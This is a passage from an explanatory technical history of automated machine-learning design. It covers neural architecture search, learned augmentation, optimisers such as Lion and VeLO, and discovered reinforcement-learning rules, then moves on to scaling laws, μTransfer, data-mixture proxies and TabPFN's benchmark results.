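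DARTS beat the fixed network on seven of the ten tasks but lost to the experts on seven. It could also fail badly. On the gesture task, it made more than twice as many mistakes as a publicly available network.

Tu and colleagues also trained all 15,625 cells from NAS-Bench-201 on the gesture and fluid tasks. The cells' rankings on these tasks had no correlation with their ranking on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs.

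The results suggest that the search space matters at least as much as the search algorithm. In DenseNAS's search space, random search did about as well as DenseNAS's own algorithm. AMBER used the older ENAS algorithm in a space with wider filters suited to sequences such as DNA, and did better than DARTS on the three tasks where it was tested.

### Refining a whole family of designs

If the search space accounts for so much of the result, it makes sense to work on the space directly. Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues did this at Facebook in *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020). They began with a loosely constrained family of four-stage convolutional networks. Each stage has its own number of blocks, its own width (the number of filters) and two settings for the inside of a block, which allows about 10¹⁸ networks.

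Instead of looking for the best one, they drew 500 at random, trained each for ten passes through ImageNet, and computed the share with an error below each level e:

$$F(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[e_i < e]$$

They then proposed a restriction, drew 500 networks from the smaller family, and compared its curve with the original family's. The networks were small and trained only briefly, so a hundred runs took about as much computation as training one ResNet-50 in full.

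Forcing all four stages to share the two inner settings left the curve almost unchanged, so they simplified the family at no loss. Next they looked at examples of good and bad networks and noticed that the good ones grew wider from stage to stage. Requiring this improved the curve substantially. Requiring later stages to have more blocks helped as well, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The best remaining networks roughly followed a straight line, in which the width of block j is

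$$w_j \approx w_0 + w_a\, j$$

The final family, RegNet, consists of networks that follow this line in steps. With comparable training and computation, its members were more accurate than EfficientNets and up to five times as fast on GPUs. The best ones had about 20 blocks regardless of size, which contradicts Tan and Le's rule of adding depth as a network grows. A program trained the sampled networks, while people studied the plots and decided what to restrict. This gave them a rule they could read and reuse, rather than the single network an ordinary search produces.

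In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues at Facebook and Berkeley (2022) revised a convolutional network without automated search. By then many researchers had moved from convolutional networks to transformers, which let every part of an input draw on every other part. The revised network, ConvNeXt, used only standard convolutional parts. It reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet and beat the Swin Transformer, a leading transformer design, at finding objects and labelling pixels. Convolutional networks carefully designed by hand could therefore still match transformers.

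### Why the original transformer lasted

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolutionary search on English-to-German translation to improve the transformer. The starting population included the human-designed transformer, so the search did not have to discover it. At large sizes, the resulting network matched the original's quality with half the computation. At about 7 million parameters, it scored 0.7 points higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The search used 200 TPU chips and cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021). That paper's own DARTS-style search cost about $1,250 and found a slightly better network in three of four runs.

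*Primer* (2021) presents a language model, found by a later search, that needed less than half the transformer's computation to reach the same quality. The paper tested each change in two separate codebases and found that two changes gave the most robust improvements. One squares the output of the max(0, z) step. The other adds a small convolution inside the attention layers, which let words draw on each other, so that each word's values also mix with those of its neighbours.

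Most developers still kept the original design, probably because the gain was too small to justify switching. Doubling the computation used to train an ordinary transformer gives about the same benefit, and developers can keep using its existing software, tuned settings and trained weights. The useful parts of Primer were also easy to adopt separately. The Primer paper recommended starting with an ordinary transformer and adding just the two changes, so even a successful search resulted in a modified version of the human design.

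### Small devices and unfamiliar data

Architecture search can still be useful even if most of these findings are correct. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey, treats random search as a useful baseline but says that guided methods find good architectures more efficiently, which agrees with the NAS-Bench-101 results.

Search is especially useful when a network has to fit a particular device. Each chip runs some operations faster than others, so the best design for one phone may be slow on another, and a program can repeat the search for each. *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021) covers this as a field of its own. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes HAT, a method for transformers, as building the hardware's limits into the search. But Radosavovic and colleagues found that RegNets,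 which follow simple design rules, were also surprisingly effective at sizes suited to phones.

The case for using architecture search on unfamiliar data is that there is no good human design to copy. On NAS-Bench-360, DARTS had a median improvement of 14.6% over the default Wide ResNet. Using the same computation to tune the Wide ResNet's settings gained only 0.1%, so the architecture mattered on these tasks. Tu and colleagues recommend the fixed Wide ResNet when there is only enough computation for a quick search. Someone with enough computation for DARTS can also train the Wide ResNet and keep whichever does better on validation data, which would guard against failures like the one on hand gestures. These tests still used search spaces that people had designed for photographs. AgentNAS, the 2026 system from Jeong and colleagues, has a language model write a new search space for each task,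 and it beat the experts' networks on all ten tasks.

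## Searching for training methods and learning rules, 2018 to 2025

Yang and colleagues had found that the training procedure could change a network's accuracy by more than architecture search did. People had designed most of those procedures by hand. Researchers had tried to automate parts of them since the early 1990s, when they evolved simple rules for changing a small network's weights. From 2018, researchers used far more computing power to search for ways to alter training images, better rules for changing weights, and whole learning algorithms.

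### AutoAugment and RandAugment

AlexNet's designers chose how to crop, mirror and recolour their photographs, and six years later most image researchers still used much the same changes. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, let a program choose from 16 operations, such as rotating an image, slanting it or inverting its colours. Each operation has a probability, with 11 possible values, and a strength, with 10. A sub-policy applies two operations in order. One that the search found for photographs of house numbers slants the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. A policy consists of five sub-policies, and during training the program picks one at random for each image. The number of possible policies is

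$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

The search worked much like Zoph and Le's, with a controller that made 30 decisions to specify each policy. To save time, the program tested each policy by training a small network on only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. After testing about 15,000 policies, the team merged the best five and used the result to train large networks on the full dataset. The search took about 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

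The best network had an error rate of 1.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with the previous record of 2.1%. The policies also suited their data. The policy for house numbers often inverted colours, which makes sense because a white 7 on black is still a 7. Good policies for CIFAR-10 almost never inverted colours.

Cubuk and colleagues also tested random policies from the same space. On one Wide ResNet, the policy found by search had an error of 2.6%, while random policies averaged 3.1%, the same as cutout alone. Keeping the operations it used but randomising their probabilities and strengths gave an error of 3.0%, so the choice of operations accounted for little of the gain.

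A year later, *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaced the whole policy with two numbers, N and M. For each image, the program picks N operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at strength M. There are only about a hundred combinations of N and M, so a few can be tested directly on the full-sized network, without a separate search. The team tried five on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

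| Dataset and network | Standard changes | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| House numbers, Wide ResNet | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

AutoAugment kept a lead of 0.2 to 0.3 points over RandAugment at detecting objects in photographs, but its search took about 15,000 GPU-hours, while RandAugment's designers tried six settings.

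RandAugment did so well largely because the best distortion strength depends on the size of the problem. Cubuk and colleagues found that wider networks needed stronger distortions and, to their surprise, so did larger training sets. AutoAugment chose its distortion strengths using a small network and 4,000 images, because its space of 10³² policies was practical to search only on a small problem. Those strengths were too weak for large networks and full datasets. On the 4,000 images, AutoAugment was still more accurate, with 87.7% to RandAugment's 86.8%.

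The earlier searches helped people find the simpler method. Cubuk and colleagues noticed that the strengths of different operations in learned policies changed similarly during training, which suggested that one shared number might be enough. People still wrote the list of operations, and not every operation helped. Adding rotation to a random selection of operations raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while adding posterisation, which reduces the number of colours, lowered it by 0.3.

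### Evolving a learning algorithm from basic arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) made the search space as general as they could. Each candidate program has three parts: Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for one example, and Learn uses the correct label to update the memory. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that a student might learn before calculus, such as adding, multiplying, taking a maximum or drawing a random number. The list includes no derivatives or network layers. To score a program, the system runs Predict and Learn on each training example in turn, then runs only Predict on validation examples.

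Good programs are rare in such a space. Real and colleagues first made the problem easier by allowing only the operations that a known solution needs and fixing the program's length to match. Even then, only about one random program in ten million fitted simple linear data as well as linear regression. Regularised evolution, which removes the oldest candidate, was about five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew on harder problems.

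In the same restricted setting, they labelled data with a small two-layer network to see whether evolution could recover it. When they scored programs on a single task, evolution simply wrote that network's weights into the program. When they used 100 tasks, each with different weights, the program had to learn the weights, and evolution found a way to do it. In ordinary notation, with x for the input, y for the label, W and v for the two layers' weights and η for the learning rate, the program computes

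$$\hat{y} = v \cdot \max(0, Wx), \qquad e = y - \hat{y}$$

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, e\, (v \odot h)\, x^{\top}, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta\, e\, h$$

where h is 1 for each active hidden unit and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The update for W is exactly what backpropagation prescribes. The update for v is an approximation, because the exact version would use each unit's output in place of h. Nobody had given the program either rule, though the short list of operations made them much easier to find.

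For the main experiment, the team removed these restrictions and started from empty programs. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores, and each task was to tell two categories of small images apart. In 13 of 20 runs, evolution found an algorithm that beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best one reached 84.1% accuracy on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, compared with 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for logistic regression. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, scaled each gradient to length 1, and made its predictions with the sum of all its past weights, all techniques that people had already invented in some form.

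Evolution also adapted algorithms to their tasks. Searches that started from the rediscovered network produced a falling learning rate in all 30 repetitions when training was short, compared with 3 of 30 when it was longer.

These algorithms were still far from competitive with modern networks. They handled one example at a time and had no loops, so they couldn't use convolution or any technique that works on a batch, and evolution had to discover each layer separately. They also needed a lot of human work afterwards. For example, a program might set its learning rate to the product of two unrelated quantities that happened to give a good value on the training tasks. Someone had to find that line and replace it with a constant before the program would work on other tasks.

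### How people turned a search result into Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched only for an optimiser, the part of the learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. They started from AdamW instead of an empty program. AdamW, the standard optimiser for large networks, is Adam with a separate penalty on large weights. An evolutionary search then inserted, deleted and altered instructions, using 45 mathematical functions. (Later systems such as AlphaEvolve had language models propose the changes.) In a separate test, the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

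Each trial trained a small model for at most 20 minutes, and the whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days. Programs often overfitted these small tasks, so their scores kept rising while their results on larger tasks got worse. The team tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

The winning program was hard to read even after software had deleted the instructions with no effect. It limited the size of the gradient, took its arcsine, blended it with a running average, and divided the result by the square root of its own square. It also computed a hyperbolic cosine that it never used. People removed the cosine, and then the limit and the arcsine after finding that the program worked as well without them. They recognised that dividing a number by the square root of its square leaves only its sign. They also merged two blending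 steps, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, into a single average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step. (The unrounded constants give 99.7%.)

They called the result Lion. The table below shows it beside AdamW, where g is the gradient, θ is a parameter, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. The AdamW column leaves out two small corrections.

| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
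| Direction | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g | c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g |
| Scale | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | none |
| Update | θ ← θ − η(m/√v + λθ) | θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ) |
| Memory for the next step | m and v | m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g |
| Usual constants | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.99 |

Suppose a parameter's gradient has recently been 3 about half the time and −2 the rest. The gradient's average, m, is about 0.5 and the average of its square, v, is about 6.5, so AdamW moves the parameter by 0.5/√6.5, or about 0.2, times the learning rate. Lion moves it by the full learning rate, because c is positive whether the next gradient is 3 or −2. Lion therefore takes larger steps at the same learning rate, and in Chen and colleagues' examples it uses a tenth of AdamW's learning rate and ten times AdamW's penalty. Lion also needs less memory, because it stores one running average for each parameter instead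 of two.

Lion's gains varied widely. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, but the gain shrank to 0.65 points with strong image augmentation and was only 0.1 points on ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues also trained language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters on a very large dataset, and the models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the comparison optimiser.

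Other researchers reported less favourable results for Lion. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison in which AdamW, Lion and a third optimiser did about equally well, except on a few tasks where AdamW was better, and a later comparison, on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, that found little difference. *Adam-mini* (2024), which presents a rival optimiser, reports that Lion was hard to tune and did worse than AdamW on two small language models. Lion can also fail when the learning rate is too high. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that a model with 520 million parameters trained with Lion had a loss of 3.27 at the best learning rate, 3.28 at twice that rate and 7.82 at four times that rate.

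Part of the disagreement probably comes from how carefully each team tuned AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey, lists nine groups of settings that a fair comparison should tune, and warns that a weak AdamW baseline makes a new optimiser look better than it is. But Lion's central idea has some independent support. A separate evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based updates.

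### VeLO, an optimiser that is itself a network

A learned optimiser replaces the update formula with a neural network. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest attempt to train one. For every parameter of the model being trained, a tiny network with four units per hidden layer takes in information about recent gradients and outputs the update. A larger network generates the tiny networks' weights, one set for each group of the model's parameters. Its inputs include the training loss and how much of the run remains, so it can adjust those weights as training proceeds.

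Training VeLO is another case of an outer loop around an inner one. If ψ stands for VeLO's own weights and L(ψ) for a model's final loss after VeLO has trained it, the outer loop has to find a ψ that makes L low across many kinds of model. L is so sensitive to small changes in ψ that ordinary backpropagation is unstable. Metz and colleagues instead changed ψ slightly in a random direction ε and in the opposite direction, trained a model to completion each way, and compared the results:

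$$\nabla_{\psi} L \approx \frac{L(\psi + \sigma\varepsilon) - L(\psi - \sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\varepsilon$$

Here σ is the size of the change. Averaging over many directions and tasks gives a usable slope, but each estimate requires complete training runs. The total was about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3 according to *Celo2* (2026).

So much training was worthwhile only if VeLO worked well on many new problems, and at first it seemed to. It was tested on 83 small tasks that resembled the ones used to train it. VeLO beat every hand-designed optimiser that had only its learning rate tuned, and on about half of the tasks it trained more than four times as fast as Adam. A single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 tuning trials of a more flexible optimiser on over 85% of the tasks.

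Further from them, it did worse. Metz and colleagues found that it fell behind tuned optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and did badly on runs of more than 200,000 steps. It was unstable on a language model with 8 billion parameters, and it often damaged a model when asked to continue training it. They also used it to train a simulated four-legged robot by two reinforcement learning methods. With one, the robot learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam, and with the other it learned only to stand still.

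In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks against five common optimisers with default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task. Its designers had said it needed no tuning, but the user must specify the number of training steps in advance, and this number strongly affected the results. When given the full number, VeLO reached the target training loss in time on a task with molecules but not on one with advertising data; when given three quarters of it, the reverse happened.

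Later learned optimisers took much less compute to train. Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours and, unlike VeLO, remained stable when used to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where it beat a well-tuned AdamW. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved on Celo2, but Muon, a newer optimiser designed by hand, still had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion parameters. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) introduced an optimiser that took only 0.87 GPU-hours to train. An image transformer trained with AdamW was more accurate, but tuning AdamW for that one task took 7.5 GPU-hours.

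### Discovered rules for reinforcement learning

Under hand-designed rules for reinforcement learning, the learning program, called the agent, usually predicts its future reward and favours actions that turn out better than predicted. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) showed that a program could find both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions.

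*disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the web page for a paper in *Nature*, describes a much larger version from Google DeepMind. A network takes a stretch of an agent's experience as input and outputs targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions, including some predictions whose meaning nobody specifies. The agent adjusts itself towards these targets. Many agents learn this way in different games, while an outer loop changes the network so that the agents earn more reward.

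The resulting rule, Disco57, beat all existing rules on Atari video games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86 on a scale where a human player scores 1. The search had used the same games, so the rule's success on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which the search had not used, is better evidence that the rule is general. A second rule, discovered in a wider range of environments, did better still. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the methods of searching for such rules, so it remained unclear which method was best.

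### Formulas and networks as learning rules

Lion's rule takes three lines, and a reader can predict some of its behaviour without running it. Every step has the same size before the penalty, so the learning rate has to be smaller than AdamW's. Lion doesn't need AdamW's correction for starting its averages at zero, because that correction can't change a sign. It is less clear why the rule works. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which limits overfitting, and one of their networks did have a higher training error with Lion but better validation accuracy. *Adam-mini* nevertheless calls Lion's design principle "largely unclear".

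Nobody can read VeLO in this way, because its behaviour depends on more than a million learned weights, so Metz and colleagues studied it by experiment. They trained three small models and recorded the size of every step. VeLO increased its step size at the start and reduced it towards the end, as people often do with a learning rate, though nobody had programmed it to. Its step sizes also differed by as much as a millionfold, even between parts of the same model. None of the hand-designed optimisers they examined varied this much. These experiments can't guarantee how VeLO will behave on a larger model.

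Oh and colleagues studied their discovered rule in a similar way and found that its predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be. Researchers have occasionally gone further and rewritten a learned rule in a readable form. In one case, they analysed a network that had learned one component of a reinforcement learning rule, then wrote a short formula based on what they saw. Both the network and the formula matched or beat the best existing methods on simulated robots.

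## Pretrained models replace many searches, 2018 to 2026

Most people who build on machine learning now start from a pretrained model, which one laboratory has trained on broad data and many others reuse. They no longer choose an architecture or a learning rule. Image researchers had reused AlexNet's features in this way since 2013. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language network that had learned by filling in missing words, and users adapted it to their own tasks by training it a little further on labelled examples. With GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, users could often skip this further training and instead describe the task and give a few examples in the input.

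### What the user still chooses

A company employee can now sort customer complaints into ten categories by writing an instruction for a language model, without designing features or training a model. The employee still chooses the language model, the wording of the instruction, the examples or documents to include, and how to test the results.

An instruction's wording behaves much like a hyperparameter, so someone who tries fifty instructions and keeps the best one needs to test it on complaints that weren't used to choose it. Reusing a pretrained model also adds a new problem, because the model may have seen the answers to a test from a public dataset during pretraining. Users can't check this unless the laboratory discloses its training data.

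### Predicting a run too large to repeat

Laboratories have to make all the other choices, and they can't make them by trial and error on the full model. Sixty random trials would take sixty times the computation of the final run, which may occupy thousands of chips for months. Laboratories therefore experiment on small models and extrapolate to the full one.

One way to extrapolate is with a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as a model, its data or its computation grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2020 that the loss of language models follows simple curves over a very wide range of sizes. A common form is

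$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, E is a floor that more computation can't lower, and A and α are constants fitted to small runs. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the part of the loss above E by the same factor.

Suppose three small runs with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations reach losses of 3.70, 3.30 and 2.98. The first drop is 0.40 and the second is 0.32, which is 0.8 times as large. If the drops keep shrinking by that factor, they will lower the loss by another 1.28 in total, so E is 1.70. The prediction for a run with 10²⁴ operations is

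$$L(10^{24}) = 1.70 + 1.28 \times 0.8^4 \approx 2.22$$

The three runs together use about 1/9,000 as much computation as the large run. But the prediction is sensitive to small changes in their results. If the third run had reached 2.99 instead of 2.98, the same calculation would give 2.31. Laboratories reduce this sensitivity by fitting the curve to many runs.

A scaling law can also settle a design choice, such as how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. Kaplan's team concluded that with ten times the computation, a laboratory should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on more than four times as much data as the 280-billion-parameter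 Gopher. Chinchilla performed better with about the same computation. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's small experiments, in which the learning-rate schedules did not match the length of each run.

### Keeping settings stable as a network widens

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, proposed a way to tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one. Copying usually fails because the best learning rate changes with the network's width. In one of their tests, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 units.

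A hidden unit multiplies the output of each unit in the layer below by a weight and adds up the products. At each step, Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. If the inputs are about 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, a single step can change the sum by about 0.26 at a width of 256, but by about 4.1 at a width of 4,096. Dividing the learning rate by 16 at the larger width brings the change back to about 0.26.

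Lowering the rate for the whole network would create another problem. The weights that turn each word into a list of numbers don't add up over the width, so they would hardly learn. The method, called μTransfer, therefore treats the layers differently. For a network k times as wide and trained with Adam, the rule is:

| Weights | Learning rate | Spread of starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | unchanged | unchanged |
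| Hidden weights | divided by k | divided by √k |
| Output weights | divided by k | divided by k |

Transformers also need a change to the scores that determine how much each word draws on the others. The usual design divides these scores by the square root of the length of the lists of numbers being compared, while μTransfer divides them by the length itself.

In a translation test, the same amount of computation allowed either 5 trials of random settings on the full network or 64 on a copy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions, the median translation score was 35.00 when tuning the full network directly and 35.33 when using μTransfer to carry settings over from the smaller copy. Copying those settings without μTransfer's rule made training fail.

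The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which has a width of 4,096. Yang, Hu and colleagues used random search to tune a version with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters. The search took 7% as much computation as the final training run. They also retrained the full-size model with OpenAI's original settings. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick a sensible continuation.

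| Test | 6.7 billion, μTransfer | 6.7 billion, original settings | 13 billion, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – |
| LAMBADA without examples (%) | 73.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA with several examples (%) | 74.7 | 77.1 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag without examples (%) | 72.0 | 66.7 | 70.9 |

Across all the tests, the μTransfer model was comparable to the published model of twice its size. But the settings may not be the only reason for this result. The retrained model used an older way of representing word positions by mistake, and the μTransfer model used higher-precision arithmetic because training kept failing without it. The method also doesn't cover regularisation, since the right amount depends on the amount of data as well as the model's size.

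### Choosing the mixture of data

The designers of a language model must also decide how much of its training text should come from the web, books, computer code and other sources. According to *FastMix* (2026), they first relied on rules of thumb and later turned to searches with small stand-in models, called proxies. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes one such method, RegMix. RegMix trained 512 proxies of a million parameters each on different random mixtures of 17 sources, fitted a regression to predict a proxy's score from its mixture, and used the regression to pick a mixture for larger models.

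Small proxies can mislead here too. *Olmix* (2026) reports that proxies ranked mixtures much as a billion-parameter model did, as long as they had more than 15 million parameters. It recommends at least three runs per source plus three more, or at least 54 runs for 17 sources. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small proxies also become inaccurate for harder skills such as mathematics and coding. Many language-model teams therefore run large numbers of experiments on mid-sized models, which many research institutes can't afford.

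*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also used the proxies' losses partway through training, so the mixture could change as training proceeded. It did better with 128 proxies than RegMix did with 512. In all these methods, people still define the sources and pick the score that the mixture should improve. Laboratories have used similar predictions to choose ordinary training settings. In 2025, for example, researchers at the Chinese company StepFun fitted formulas that predict the best learning rate and batch size from the size of the model and its data.

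### A learning algorithm trained on invented tables

Pretraining came late to tables, where hand-made features lasted longest. A word means much the same in most documents, but a column of numbers may hold blood pressures in one table and house prices in another, so it was unclear what a model could learn from one table that would help with the next. For about twenty years, most people used gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. These methods build a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Users had to train a new model for each table, and usually tune it too.

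TabPFN learns a general method for learning from tables rather than facts about a particular table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million tables generated by a program. To make each table, the program draws its size and a random graph of causes and effects. It then sends random numbers through the graph, where each connection transforms them with a small neural network, a decision tree or some other random function, and adds noise. Finally, it picks some points in the graph as features and another as the target. In one such table, for example, a hidden quantity might drive two of the columns while a third column has no effect on the target.

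The program hides the target in some of the rows, and a transformer has to predict it from the rest. If D is the set of complete rows and x and y are the features and target of a hidden row, training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the average of

$$-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$$

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The lowest possible average comes from weighing every process that might have produced the table by how well it explains D.

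For example, suppose half of all invented tables have a yes-or-no target that always matches the first column, and in the other half the target is a coin flip. In a new table, the target matches in all three complete rows. This is certain in the first kind of table and has a chance of 1 in 8 in the second, so the odds are 8 to 1 that the table is of the first kind. The best prediction is that the next row will match with probability

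$$\frac{8}{9} \times 1 + \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.94$$

TabPFN learns to approximate this calculation, for a far larger range of processes, because doing so lowers its loss.

To use TabPFN, a user supplies a real table with labelled rows and rows to predict. In each of several layers, the network updates its representation of each cell using the other cells in its row, then the cells in the same column of the labelled rows. It outputs its predictions in one pass. Its weights don't change, so there is no training run to tune. Pretraining took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, and nobody has to repeat it for a new table.

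### The results in *Nature*

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 features. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0, which makes small differences look large. On the 29 classification datasets, TabPFN with default settings averaged 0.939 and took 2.8 seconds. CatBoost averaged 0.822 after four hours of tuning, and AutoGluon, which combines many models, averaged 0.914, also with four hours. TabPFN beat AutoGluon at predicting numbers only with five minutes of tuning and an ensemble of its own.

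TabPFN was slow to make predictions, however. With 10,000 labelled rows and 10 features, it took 0.2 seconds to make a prediction for one new row, a thousand times as long as CatBoost. Hollmann and colleagues expected boosted trees to do better on larger tables. They advised data scientists to keep cleaning data, designing features and deciding how to frame the problem.

Later versions raised the limits on table size. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, gives the figures.

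| Version | Released | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

These limits are approximate. Grinsztajn, Bonetto and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-2.5*, gave 50,000 rows for that version when they introduced it.

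### The standing on TabArena

TabArena is a public leaderboard for methods that make predictions from tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, checked 1,053 datasets by hand and kept only 51, rejecting the others because they were duplicates, had quality problems or didn't represent a real prediction task, among other reasons. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. The expected share of comparisons that method A wins against method B is

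$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where R is the rating. When TabArena started in 2025, TabPFN v2 led on small datasets, but boosted trees were still strong contenders overall. Jäger and colleagues report the following ratings for September 2026.

| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 |
| TabFM, Google's pretrained model | 1,780 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, "extreme" setting, 4 hours | 1,737 |
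| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,404 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,394 |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1,352 |

By the formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the best of these boosted trees in about 93% of comparisons and AutoGluon in about 68%. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, a variant that computes for longer, reached 1,910. Competitors' reports also show pretrained models ahead. *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI, 2026), for example, shows them leading the official leaderboard of 16 November, which had 109 entries.

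TabArena leaves out some of the hardest cases, because its datasets are small to medium and suit a random split into training and test rows. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier pretrained models on 142 more varied datasets. At least one pretrained model clearly beat the trees and ordinary neural networks on half of the datasets, and matched the best of those on another 20%. But the pretrained models did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows, and on tasks where the test rows come from a new group, such as a hospital missing from the training data. TabPFN-3.5 later ranked first overall on this benchmark, though tuned neural networks still did best on large tables and new groups.

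Results on medical data are similar. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small diabetes and heart datasets but lost on two large sets of intensive-care records, scoring 0.792 against XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other. A hospital with a large table therefore still has good reason to train its own XGBoost model for comparison.

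### Who designs, and who can check

People now design the program that generates the artificial tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed how such a program draws its functions and how often each category appears, and stopped it from distorting the targets afterwards. These changes alone raised the model's TabArena rating for predicting numbers by 228 points. Few users will see these choices. Google Cloud, for example, offers TabFM inside its BigQuery database, where a single command returns predictions with no separate training step.

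Reusing a pretrained model has advantages for oversight. A specialist team can test one model on hundreds of datasets, which few of its users could do, and can correct a fault for everyone at once. When the model is trained on invented tables, its training data contains no patients' records and none of the real datasets used for testing. A small clinic may well get a better model by reusing one than by building its own.

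The disadvantage is that everyone who uses the same pretrained model inherits the same faults. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists 98 published uses in health care and the life sciences, and *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a hospital tool built on TabPFN that predicts whether breathing support through a mask will work. Suppose two banks use unrelated models that each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, 1% of good applicants are refused by both banks. If the banks share a model that makes the same errors at both, that figure rises to 10%. The real overlap would be smaller, because each bank gives the model its own table of data, but it could still be much larger than with unrelated models.

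Outsiders also can't fully inspect some of the strongest models. Prior Labs publishes the weights of TabPFN-3.5 for research and evaluation but keeps the methods behind the "Thinking" version secret, and Neuralk-AI doesn't disclose the size or layout of its best model. A small group maintains TabArena, the leaderboard that ranks these models, and several of its members disclose that they work at Prior Labs. The leaderboard's code and data are public.

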